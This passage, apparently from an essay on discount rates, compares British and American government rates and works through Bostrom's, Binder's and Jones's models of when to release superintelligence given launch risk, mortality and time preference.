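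However, only ten economists and seven philosophers commented on pure time preference, so nobody can work out how much of the average is an uncertainty discount. The averages would probably have been lower if every respondent had kept extinction risk separate. But extinction risk cannot easily explain the averages entirely, because the economists who gave a positive ρ averaged about 1.5 percent, more than seven times the figure their colleague suggested for catastrophe.

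Even a survey with clear questions would show only what experts think. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, argues that choosing values for the formula takes moral judgement, which knowledge of moral theory doesn't supply. A philosopher may know every argument against pure time preference and still have no special ability to choose between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. This seems too pessimistic about zero, because there are arguments for exactly that value, but it is a fair warning about choosing among small positive rates.

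### The British rate and its parts

Governments have to choose a number anyway. The British government's manual for appraising public spending, the Green Book, used 3.5 percent for benefits up to 30 years away until October 2026. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued that February, divides the rate as follows:

| Part of the rate | Percent a year |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5 |
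| Catastrophic risk | 1.0 |
| Growing wealth (growth of 2 percent, η of 1) | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 |

For effects on health and life, the guidance leaves out the wealth term because another year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Two thirds of the remaining 1.5 percent rate is the allowance for catastrophe, and one third is impatience.

The guidance separates the two reasons for discounting unusually clearly, at least on paper. Under the guidance, officials should also repeat the calculation without pure time preference for projects lasting more than 50 years, and explain the difference. The guidance describes this difference as an estimate of how much wealth pure time preference alone transfers from future people to present ones.

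HM Treasury's catastrophe term is 1 percent a year, ten times Stern's allowance for extinction, but it is meant to cover more than extinction. The Treasury describes it as an allowance for unpredictable risks, such as natural disasters, that an appraisal would normally omit. It says the term also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to be larger when people are richer.

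The Treasury commissioned an independent review of the whole approach. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the old term combined existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended leaving individual mortality out of the rate and accounting for obsolescence, such as the arrival of a rival drug, when estimating a project's benefits.

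Their proposed rate is 3 percent, built up in three steps:

1. They keep pure time preference at 0.5 percent, lower growth to 1.5 percent and raise η to 1.25. The Ramsey formula then gives 2.375 percent.
2. They subtract 0.5 points for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which leaves 1.875 percent. After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules, they round it to 2 percent.
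3. They add 1 point because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy.

The subtraction for disasters is consistent with the old rate's addition for catastrophes, because the two adjustments concern different events. A catastrophe that kills everyone, such as a large asteroid impact, ends a project's benefits, which is a reason for a higher rate. Disasters that leave survivors poorer, such as a smaller impact, are a reason for a lower rate because help is worth more to those survivors.

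The 1 percent added at the end is the same size as the old catastrophe term but has a different justification. A new railway brings its largest benefits when the economy is booming and more people travel, which is when people need extra benefits least. The 1 percent is a premium for that pattern, not the probability that the railway will never carry anyone. The case for it looks weaker for the heart treatment, because the drug still works in a recession. Freeman and Groom would rarely allow exceptions. They propose 1.5 percent for projects that are most useful in bad times, such as pandemic preparations.

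They also recommend ending the separate health rate. Officials would convert health benefits into money, let the value of health rise over time, and discount the result at the ordinary rate. If the value of health rises by 2 percent a year, discounting at the ordinary 3 percent is equivalent to discounting health itself at about 1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent under the February guidance.

The reviewers say there is little good evidence about the public's pure time preference, and they keep the rate at 0.5 percent partly on the basis of expert opinion. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, had recommended zero. The 0.5 percent rate matches the median response from economists in the 2018 survey, but Freeman and Groom were two of that survey's four authors, so the match is not independent confirmation.

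The Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the government has accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, has cut the headline rate to 3 percent, and will review the rate every five years. The reviewers had also proposed replacing the extra calculation without pure time preference with a year-by-year display of undiscounted benefits. Readers could then judge fairness between generations, but they could no longer see how much of the result came from pure time preference.

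### American rates drawn from markets

The United States has mostly started from market returns, an approach Mintz-Woo calls descriptivism because it takes its numbers from people's observed preferences. The British approach is closer to what he calls prescriptivism, which also draws on ethical argument.

Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), contains the main American instructions for analysing regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate came from the return on long-term government bonds after inflation, and the higher one from the average return on private capital before tax. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent, mainly because bond returns had fallen. It accounted for lost private investment separately, by giving displaced capital a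 higher value.

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which brought back the discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending and leasing. In that circular's 2026 appendix, OMB (2026) still bases the rates for cash payments on a forecast of market interest rates.

| Rate on consumption | Weight on a benefit in 30 years | ρ left after subtracting 2 percent for growing wealth |
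|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (2023 revision) | 0.55 | 0 percent |
| 3 percent (2003, bonds) | 0.41 | 1 percent |
| 7 percent (2003, private capital) | 0.13 | 5 percent |

The last column uses the wealth term from the February Green Book. Its values, like the values of ρ derived from Arrow's market returns, do not reliably measure time preference. The withdrawal of the revision did not mean that officials in Washington had become more impatient. Some fear of catastrophe may also affect market returns, but no one can tell from the returns how large that fear is.

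The choice of rate still has large effects. Nesje and colleagues mention a recalculation by the first Trump administration in which raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent cut the estimated harm from a ton of carbon dioxide by a factor of seven. Market rates are useful evidence of what a government gives up by funding one project instead of another. An agency that discounts health at 7 percent still hasn't established whether a later recovery is less likely or less valuable, because market rates don't measure either.

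### A benefit thirty years away

The February Green Book makes it possible to remove one reason for discounting and keep the other. Suppose a project will produce a benefit of 1,000 in 30 years, measured in either money or health.

| Parts of the rate kept | Rate (percent) | Present value of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Money: timing, catastrophe and growing wealth | 3.5 | 356 |
| Money: catastrophe and growing wealth | 3.0 | 412 |
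| Health: timing and catastrophe | 1.5 | 640 |
| Health: catastrophe only | 1.0 | 742 |
| Health: timing only | 0.5 | 861 |

Removing the half-percent timing term raises the value by about 16 percent, whether the benefit is money or health. For money, this happens to match the result under the new headline rate of 3 percent, which the reviewers reached by keeping the timing term and changing other parts of the rate.

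If the catastrophe term is a true hazard rate, the value of 742 implies a 26 percent chance of losing the benefit within 30 years. That is hard to believe as a general figure, given the mixture that Freeman and Groom found in the old term. With Stern's 0.1 percent rate for extinction and no discount for timing, the same health benefit would be worth 970. In this example, the uncertainty about how much risk to include changes the value by more than twice as much as dropping the discount for timing does.

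## How each kind of discount changes the best release date

A discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by about a quarter, whatever the reason for the discount. But the best release date depends on that reason. A yearly risk of death that the release would remove is a reason to release sooner. Impatience, or a risk that will continue even after the release, is often a reason to wait longer.

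Bostrom's timing model for superintelligence can show why, because it has separate terms for the chance of dying, the chance of a disastrous launch and the discount rate. The model counts only people alive now and adds up their expected years of life.

### The timing model

The model has five inputs:

- m0 is the yearly chance of death before release. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the yearly chance of death after a successful release. He sets it at 1/1400, or about 0.07 percent.
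- p0 is the launch risk, the probability that a release today would kill everyone.
- s is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. After a wait of t years, launch risk is p0·e^(−st).
- ρ is the rate of pure time preference.

When the yearly chance of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. For the 1,400, he assumes that superintelligence would find treatments for ageing good enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

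If the only choice were to release now or never, releasing now would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − p0) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any launch risk below 97 percent. The limit is that high almost entirely because success is assumed to raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If success raised it only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom told a reader that the model leaves out too much to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

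Waiting is usually possible, though, and it makes the launch safer. If release comes after t years, the expected number of life-years is

(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−st)) × 1/m1.

The first term is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving until release, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow success. Bostrom includes pure time preference by adding ρ to every m0 and m1.

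### When to stop waiting

The best release date is the one at which waiting slightly longer would do as much harm as good. Let p be the launch risk on that date, and let V = 1/(m1 + ρ) be the value of life after a successful launch. Waiting has the following effects, each given as a yearly rate.

1. People get a year of ordinary life before they face the launch, which is worth 1.
2. Launch risk falls by s × p, which is worth s·p·V.
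3. The launch itself is worth (1 − p)V on average. A share m0 of people die before it happens, and everyone else gets it later, which lowers its value by ρ. The loss is (m0 + ρ)(1 − p)V.

At the best date the gains equal the loss:

1 + s·p·V = (m0 + ρ)(1 − p)V.

Dividing both sides by V, and writing m1 + ρ for 1/V, gives

m1 + ρ + s·p = (m0 + ρ)(1 − p).

Moving the terms with p to one side gives the rule:

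release once launch risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + s).

If launch risk is already below this threshold, the best release date is today. Otherwise, the best wait is ln(p0/threshold)/s years. The threshold's numerator is the drop in the yearly chance of death that release would bring, so the more lives a release would save each year, the more launch risk is worth accepting.

### Adding 3 percent in different ways

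Suppose launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. The continuous rate s is then −ln(0.9), or 0.105. With no discount, the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent, and launch risk reaches it after about eight months.

The table shows how this case changes with a 3 percent annual discount, applied in several ways, and with a doubt that does not grow with time. The 0.7 years and the 2.6 years for pure time preference match Bostrom's published results. The other rows are new calculations using his formulas.

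| What is added | Release once launch risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6 percent | 0.7 years |
| Pure time preference of 3 percent | 15.1 percent | 2.6 years |
| Unavoidable hazard of 3 percent (added to m0 and m1) | 15.1 percent | 2.6 years |
| Avoidable hazard of 3 percent (added to m0 only) | 33.9 percent | None |
| A one-off 50 percent chance that a safe release leaves mortality unchanged | 18.1 percent | 0.9 years |

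Impatient people should wait longer because most of what release offers here is very far away. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years that people can expect anyway are worth 18. Success then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of the 35 times it would be without discounting. A failed launch would still take away the next few years, which keep most of their value. An impatient person therefore has less to gain from a launch and nearly as much to lose, so they want it to be safer.

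An unavoidable hazard gives the same date for a different reason. If an asteroid had a 3 percent chance each year of killing everyone, with or without superintelligence, actual life expectancy would be 33 years after a successful launch and 18 years without one. That risk is unrealistically high for an asteroid, but it keeps the comparison fair. Someone who cares equally about every year of life would make the same choice as the impatient person, because the chance of not surviving to a future year lowers its expected value as much as impatience would. The date depends on ρ and the unavoidable hazard, h, only through their sum. This kind of event also passes Mintz-Woo's test for inclusion in a discount rate.

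More realistic rates make less difference. Stern's 0.1 percent rate for extinction would lengthen the wait by less than a month, and the British government's 0.5 percent rate for pure time preference would bring the total wait to about a year.

An avoidable hazard has the opposite effect. Suppose the extra 3 percent comes from a disease that superintelligence would cure. The yearly chance of death before release rises from 2.5 to 5.5 percent, while the chance afterwards stays at 0.07 percent. More than twice as many people now die during each year of waiting, so a launch risk of up to 34 percent is worth accepting. The 20 percent risk in this case is already well below that.

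Many real hazards are partly avoidable. Bostrom, for example, expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. If release would remove just over a quarter of the 3 percent hazard, and the rest would continue, releasing at once would still be best. An official allowance for catastrophe, such as the 1 percent in the February Green Book, does not separate the disasters a new technology might prevent from those it could not. This hardly matters for most public projects, such as a new railway, because they will not prevent a war. But for a technology that might, using the whole allowance as a discount rate could make a reason to release sooner count as a reason to wait.

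Delay also risks losing the chance to release at all. Bostrom lists a short moratorium becoming a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. A ban would end the benefit, but people would go on living ordinary lives. Because this risk threatens the benefit only until release, it works like an avoidable hazard and favours an earlier date. In the case above, a 0.23 percent chance per year of losing the option is enough to make immediate release best, because launch risk starts only 1.4 percentage points above the threshold.

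The last row of the table shows the effect of doubt about whether the technology works, with a 50 percent chance that even a safe launch lengthens nobody's life. A safe launch is then worth 720 years on average, halfway between 1,400 if the technology works and 40 if it doesn't. That is still 18 times what people have now, so the doubt adds only about three months to the wait. The chance that superintelligence leaves mortality unchanged would have to be about 89 percent to lengthen the wait as much as a 3 percent discount rate does. A discount rate and a one-off doubt can therefore lead to different release dates even if they reduce the benefit by the same amount in a particular year.

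These dates are all less precise than they look. Without discounting, people can expect 1,120 years of life if the technology is released today and 1,121 if it is released on the best date. Waiting 2.6 years would lower the figure to 1,115. A commenter on Bostrom's paper recoded the model and found that an 11-year wait would reduce life expectancy by only about 10 percent. So even a small concern for something outside the model, such as the future generations discussed in the next section, could move the best date by a decade.

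### Counting mortality twice

Suppose a health ministry uses Bostrom's model and discounts at 3 percent, with 2.5 percentage points for the chance of death and 0.5 for impatience. The model already includes the chance of death as m0, so ρ should be 0.5 percent, and the best wait is about one year. If an official enters the full 3 percent as ρ, the model counts the chance of death twice and the best wait becomes 2.6 years, even without new information about the technology or its dangers.

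Counting ordinary mortality a second time in ρ moves the best release date in the wrong direction. If people really faced an additional 2.5 percent yearly chance of death that the release would remove, it would be best to release at once. Double counting delays the release instead, because the model applies ρ after launch as well as before it. Any mortality included in ρ therefore continues after release, as if the cure had not worked.

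The same caution applies to other parts of an official rate. The American rate of 7 percent measures the return on private capital, not impatience. If the official used it as ρ anyway, the wait would be 4.8 years.

### When life after release is better

So far release has made life longer but no better. Superintelligence might also make people healthier and richer, and the heart treatment of the earlier sections would certainly make its patients more comfortable. Bostrom includes this by giving each year after release a higher weight. Let q be the value of a year of life after release divided by the value of a year before it. The same steps as before give a new threshold:

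release once launch risk falls to (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q)/(m0 + ρ + s).

When q is 1, this is the old rule. When q is larger, impatience still reduces the value of living for centuries, which favours waiting, but it also makes people reluctant to postpone a better life, which favours release.

The value of q determines which effect is stronger. Consider someone so impatient that she cares only about the next moment. Without release, that moment is worth 1 to her. With release, it is worth q if she survives the launch, or (1 − p)q on average. She will release whenever the launch risk p is below 1 − 1/q. If life would be no better afterwards, this limit is zero and she will never release.

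At the other extreme, a perfectly patient person releases once the risk falls to (m0 − m1/q)/(m0 + s). For anyone in between, the threshold is a weighted average of these two limits, and a higher ρ moves it towards 1 − 1/q. Impatience therefore raises the acceptable risk, and brings release forward, if

1 − 1/q > (m0 − m1/q)/(m0 + s),

which simplifies to

q > 1 + (m0 − m1)/s.

With s at 0.105, the turning point is about 1.23. If life after release would be more than 23 percent better, impatient people should want the release sooner than patient people. The starting level of risk does not affect this turning point.

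The effect is easier to see with a higher starting risk, so the next table uses a launch risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The middle column and the results for a patient person when q is 2 are new calculations, and the rest are Bostrom's results.

| Pure time preference | Best wait if later life is no better (q = 1) | If it is 23 percent better (q = 1.23) | If it is twice as good (q = 2) |
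|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 9.4 years | 9.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 percent | 10.4 years | 9.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 3 percent | 11.3 years | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5 percent | 12.5 years | 9.3 years | 5.7 years |

If launch risk starts at 20 percent, as in the earlier case, and later life would be twice as good, a patient person should wait about six months. A pure time preference of 0.5 percent is enough to make immediate release best.

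The reversal also applies to an unavoidable hazard, because the hazard enters the formula in the same way as ρ. People who think an asteroid may soon kill everyone have less reason to take risks for a chance to live for centuries, but more reason to start a much better life soon.

The turning point is higher when safety research is slow. If launch risk falls by only 1 percent a year, q has to exceed 3.4 before impatience favours an earlier date. If risk halves each year, an improvement of about 4 percent in the quality of life is enough. Bostrom's figures are consistent with this. With a starting risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, and a later life twice as good, the best wait rises from 22 years to 31 as the discount rate rises from 1.5 to 5 percent.

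A better life can justify only a limited amount of risk. However large q becomes, the threshold can't rise above (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + s), which is 34 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent. When the future is so good that nothing else matters, the best release date is the one that maximises the chance of reaching it. If launch risk is 50 percent and falling by a tenth each year, a short wait improves that chance, because few people die during it.

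### If launch risk falls faster or slower

Nobody has measured s for superintelligence, and the best wait can vary greatly with its value. Bostrom gives these results for a launch risk that starts at 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | No discount | ρ of 3 percent | ρ of 3 percent, later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | At once | 142 years | At once |
| 1 percent | At once | 29 years | At once |
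| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Without a discount, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early release. When progress is slow, people who wait gain little safety and risk dying before the launch. When it is fast, a short wait removes nearly all the danger.

Discounting changes the best release date most when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, a patient person would release at once and an impatient one would wait 142 years. By then, at a constant 2.5 percent yearly chance of death, only about 3 percent of the people now alive would be left to benefit. Waiting that long is therefore close to never releasing, at least in a model that counts only people alive today. If safety researchers instead halve the risk every year, pure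 time preference hardly affects the date, and their rate of progress matters far more.

s is also unlikely to be constant. Bostrom expects research to speed up once there is a finished system to study, then slow down as researchers solve the easier problems, so a pause is more useful at some stages than at others.

### If the death rate is lower than 2.5 percent

The assumption of a constant death rate is a bigger problem for the eight-month wait. Bostrom mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year. That is 0.75 percent of the world's population, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in his model. The figures differ because the chance of death rises steeply with age, so people who can expect 40 more years on average are much less likely to die this year than one in 40.

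The relevant death rate for choosing a release date is the rate during the wait, because those are the deaths that waiting causes. Ageing treatments would give all survivors the same 1,400 years, so the rule depends only on the death rate around the time of release. The comparison below uses m0 = 0.75 percent.

| What is added | Best wait if m0 is 2.5 percent | Best wait if m0 is 0.75 percent |
|---|---|---|
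| Nothing | 0.7 years | 11.4 years |
| Pure time preference of 3 percent | 2.6 years | 13.6 years |
| Unavoidable hazard of 3 percent | 2.6 years | 13.6 years |
| Avoidable hazard of 3 percent | None | None |

The waits of more than ten years are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The eight-month wait depends heavily on a simplification, but the pattern is much more robust. Impatience and an unavoidable hazard still add about two years, and an avoidable hazard still makes immediate release best.

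Medical progress would also lower m0. In a reply to readers, Bostrom wrote that advances in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait for people now alive. If new medicines halved m0 from his figure of 2.5 percent, the threshold would fall to 10 percent and the wait would grow from 0.7 to 6.6 years. He does not expect such a fall in m0 around the time when superintelligence becomes possible, since medicines need long trials and years of distribution. He thinks new weapons or wars are more likely to make that period unusually dangerous, which would favour a shorter wait. This holds only for dangers that a successful launch would remove. If the wars would continue after the launch, they are an unavoidable hazard and favour a longer wait.

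### If no single person decides

The model sets one release date for everyone, but people of different ages would prefer different dates. In Milevsky's figures, a 65-year-old's chance of death starts at 0.81 percent a year and grows with age. If launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, her best wait under the rule is a little over five years. From the age of about 77, she would want an immediate release. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer earlier dates than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that governments would choose an even earlier date if they gave extra weight to those who are worse off.

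A risky heart drug endangers only the people who take it, so a health service can accommodate these differences by offering the drug to 80-year-olds now and to 65-year-olds in five years. A catastrophic launch of superintelligence would kill people who wanted to wait as well as those willing to take the risk, so whoever chooses the date imposes a risk on people who would have chosen another date.

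No one has full control over the release date, either. Suppose a careful developer is waiting while a rival, whose system is always twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, has a yearly chance k of launching first. Waiting then loses k × p in expected safety each year and gains s × p from research, so s − k replaces s in the rule. Immediate release becomes best once k reaches 0.9 percent if launch risk starts at 20 percent, or about 8 percent if it starts at 50 percent.

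The rival may be reasoning the same way. Each developer could then launch early only because the other might, taking a risk that both would reject if they could agree to wait. The model shows how a single developer should respond to a given chance of being overtaken, but it holds that chance fixed, and the developer's own choices may well change it.

Even safety research can have less effect than expected. Binder warns in a 2021 post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to humanity, because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for everyone. Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. The threshold does not depend on the starting risk, p0, so a discovery that halves that risk from 50 to 25 percent does not make the eventual launch any safer. It brings the launch and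 its benefits forward by 6.6 years, from 9.4 years away to 2.8, but the risk on the day is still 18.6 percent. A lasting increase in the speed of safety research, s, does make the launch safer, because it lowers the threshold.

### If the release is gradual or the benefits come late

The model has a single launch that either kills everyone or succeeds completely. Bostrom thinks the main trade-offs would be the same in a gradual release. That seems right for the losses from waiting, but a gradual release could also reveal problems while they are still small, and choosing a fixed date doesn't account for the value of that information.

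The launch could also have a result worse than death. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The rule can account for this. If a failed launch would be as bad as 1,400 years of ordinary life are good, the threshold halves to 9.3 percent, and the wait in the undiscounted case rises from 0.7 to 7.3 years.

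Bostrom also assumes that mortality drops on the day of a successful launch. In practice, even a superintelligence might need years to develop treatments for ageing, test them and get them to everyone. Suppose the treatments arrive ten years after the launch, and until then people die at the old rate. For a patient person, success is still worth about 1,100 years, so the best wait increases only from eight months to nine.

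With a pure time preference of 3 percent, the same lag lengthens the wait from 2.6 years to 5.9. It reduces the value of success from 33 discounted years to 26, compared with the 18 that people already have. People face the launch risk on the first day, so it counts at full weight. The benefits begin ten years later, when discounting has removed a quarter of their weight and some of the intended recipients have died. A discount for timing therefore matters more when a technology's dangers come early and its benefits come late.

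### Aversion to risk over length of life

Few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan if they win and kills them immediately if they lose. In the basic model, accepting this bet is as good as declining it, and would be better if winning added one more year. People who refuse may think that extra years matter less to someone who already has many, which makes them averse to risk over length of life.

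Bostrom represents this attitude by valuing x years of life at x^(1−γ), where a higher γ (gamma) means more aversion. His main figure, 0.26, comes from surveys in health economics. With that value, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and someone would want about a 60 percent chance of winning before accepting the coin toss.

Risk aversion delays release, though not by much. In Bostrom's tables, if launch risk starts at 20 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and later life would be twice as good, a risk-neutral person would release at once. The wait grows to about two months when the risk-aversion parameter γ is 0.15, 1.1 years when it is 0.26, and 1.9 years when it is 0.35. With a starting risk of 50 percent, moving from risk neutrality to a γ of 0.26 lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

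These figures probably overstate the effect for an individual, because Bostrom applies risk aversion only after averaging life-years separately for a successful launch and a failed one. Ordinary deaths during the wait lower those averages, but he does not count them as a gamble. For the individual, a fatal heart attack in the first year of waiting is as final as a failed launch in that year, so someone who dislikes the risk of an early death should dislike the risk of waiting as well as the risk of launching.

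With a starting risk of 20 percent, no discounting, no improvement in the quality of life and a γ of 0.26, Bostrom's method gives a wait of about three years. Applying the same aversion to each person's own lifespan, so that every early death counts as a bad outcome whatever its cause, gives a wait of about 0.9 years, hardly longer than the 0.7 years for someone who is neutral about risk.

Bostrom's order of calculation would make sense for a government that thinks it is worse for everyone to die at once than for the same number of people to die separately over the years. But surveys of how people value their own extra years do not measure that attitude, because it concerns the fate of a whole population.

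## Whether only living people count, or future generations too

In the timing model, release is best once launch risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. The calculation counts the about 8.3 billion people a failed launch would kill, but not the children they would have had or anyone born after that. Including those future people changes the best date, and a discount rate may then move it in the opposite direction.

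Bostrom's 2026 calculation takes a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by its effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. He leaves the impersonal view for later work. That view counts the well-being of all possible future people, including those whose existence depends on the decision.

The two views hardly differ over the heart treatment, because the patients who lose by a delay already exist or will exist anyway. They differ most over extinction. On a person-affecting view, extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive and no worse, because people who are never born can't be made worse off. Online readers of Bostrom's paper argued about whether this accounts for everything bad about extinction. One defender of the view wrote that it is not obviously altruistic to create happy people while existing people suffer. A critic imagined that everyone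 became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though it makes nobody's life worse.

The defender answered that many living people want humanity to continue, so a person-affecting view gives some weight to humanity's survival if it counts people's wishes as well as their well-being. This helps, but it makes the value of all later generations depend on how much the present one happens to care about them.

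### What one percentage point of safety is worth

Bostrom himself made the impersonal case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that each year of delay in settling other stars loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that safety should still come before speed because a delay loses only a small fraction of the future lives that extinction would prevent. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

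Suppose the future ends in a billion years, when the last useful stars burn out, and every year until then is equally good once the technology has succeeded. Raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent then justifies a delay of up to 1/81 of that time, or about 12 million years. With a constant discount rate, the same improvement justifies a delay of up to ln(81/80) divided by the rate.

| Discount rate | Delay that is worth accepting to raise the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent |
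|---|---|
| 0 percent, with a billion years to come | 12 million years |
| 0.1 percent | 12 years |
| 1 percent | 1.2 years |
| 3 percent | 5 months |

The enormous delay therefore depends on a discount rate of almost exactly zero. Even a rate of one in a million per year cuts it to about 12,000 years.

The answer depends on the reason for the discount. If the rate is a pure time preference of 0.1 percent, the answer remains 12 years. If it is a hazard that would continue after success, nobody can be sure that it is 0.1 percent, and any real chance that it is zero could still justify a delay of millions of years.

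### Binder's rule

*Astronomical Waste* assumes that the delay itself is safe. Binder's 2021 model instead assumes that humanity faces a constant yearly chance b of extinction from causes other than superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence would end that danger. The only aim is to reach the good future that follows. Finding the best release date takes three steps.

1. The chance that humanity survives until year t is e^(−bt).
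2. Let P be the chance that a launch in that year succeeds. The overall chance of reaching the good future is P·e^(−bt).
3. Waiting a little longer raises P at a rate P′ and lowers the chance of survival at the rate b. The product stops rising when P′/P = b.

So humanity should wait until the proportional gain in the chance of success equals the background extinction rate. If launch risk p falls at the continuous rate s, then P is 1 − p and P′ is s·p, and the rule becomes:

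release once launch risk falls to b/(b + s).

In the earlier case, launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If b is Stern's 0.1 percent, the threshold is 0.94 percent, which launch risk reaches after 29 years. The overall chance of success is then 96 percent, compared with 80 percent for a launch today.

People alive now would lose a lot by waiting for that improvement. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the wait. In Bostrom's model, which uses a higher death rate, average life expectancy would be about 690 years, compared with 1,121 if the release came on the best date.

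The estimate of b is rough. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at one in six, with about ten percentage points of that from AI. That leaves a risk from other causes of about 0.09 percent a year. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the total risk at 5 percent and the risk from AI at about 3 percent, leaving roughly 0.03 percent a year from other causes. At the lower rate, the wait would be 41 years. They note that forecasters have little reason to predict extinction, since nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast.

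The background risk may not be constant either. In Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. If growth will reduce the danger anyway, waiting becomes safer in later decades. But if the background risk b is constant, a humanity that never launches is certain to die out eventually. In that case, if safety research stopped making progress, launching at once would be best at any risk short of certain failure.

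### Impatience now favours speed

A pure time preference at rate ρ multiplies the value of success by e^(−ρt), so b + ρ replaces b in Binder's rule. If ρ is 1 percent, the threshold rises to 9.5 percent and the wait falls from 29 years to 7. Even the British Treasury's rate of 0.5 percent shortens the wait to about 12 years. In the person-affecting case, where life after release is longer but no better, the same rate lengthens the wait by a few months.

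An unavoidable hazard has the same effect as pure time preference here too. The rates of avoidable risk, unavoidable risk and pure time preference now all favour an earlier release.

The change of direction comes from leaving out the value of life before launch. Binder ignores it because he assumes that the good future is incomparably better. Bostrom's formula for a better life after release shows what happens without that assumption, if the yearly chance of human extinction takes the place of the individual's chance of death. Let q be the total well-being of humanity in a year after success, divided by its total in a year before. If success removes all extinction risk, the threshold is

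(b + ρ − ρ/q)/(b + ρ + s).

The table uses the same launch risk as before. All its impersonal results are new calculations.

| Pure time preference | Living people only, life no better | All generations, future no better (q = 1) | All generations, twice as good (q = 2) | All generations, incomparably better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.7 years | 29.0 years | 29.0 years | 29.0 years |
| 0.1 percent | 0.7 years | 29.1 years | 25.3 years | 22.5 years |
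| 1 percent | 1.4 years | 29.9 years | 12.9 years | 7.1 years |
| 3 percent | 2.6 years | 31.4 years | 5.1 years | None |

Impatience brings release forward when q exceeds 1 + b/s, or about 1.01. The threshold for living people was 1.23. It is lower for humanity because the species is far less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die, so a successful launch changes humanity's expected survival time over the next few decades less. Almost any improvement in yearly well-being, including one from a larger population, is enough to make an impatient planner want an earlier release.

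In the bottom right cell, a planner who counts every generation still accepts a 20 percent chance of ending them all today. This is because discounting at 3 percent a year gives people living a century from now only 5 percent of the weight of people today, and gives most later generations almost none. The impersonal view leads to great caution only when ρ is low.

### When the benefit is economic growth

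In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks a related question about consumption. How long should a society run an AI that speeds up growth but might wipe out humanity? If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption (η = 1), the answer in his basic example is 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and humanity faces a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Those results correspond to 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk for each year the AI runs, with a year of life initially worth about six times a year's consumption. At first, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, while the extinction risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. After 40 years, a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, so the loss equals the 10 percent gain and society should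 switch the AI off.

Small changes in the assumptions overturn this answer. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that if the extinction risk doubles, it is best never to run the AI at all. This fits the arithmetic, because the loss is then 12 percent of consumption from the first year. Raising η also shortens the best running time. With an η of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than seven times today's consumption, however rich people become, and the best running time is only about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

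Houlden's (2024) summary for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma'*, says that Jones's simple case has constant discounting and no population growth. The discount rate doesn't affect the 40 years because it reduces the gain from AI and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. Another year of AI makes people richer in every later year, and extinction would take away those same years.

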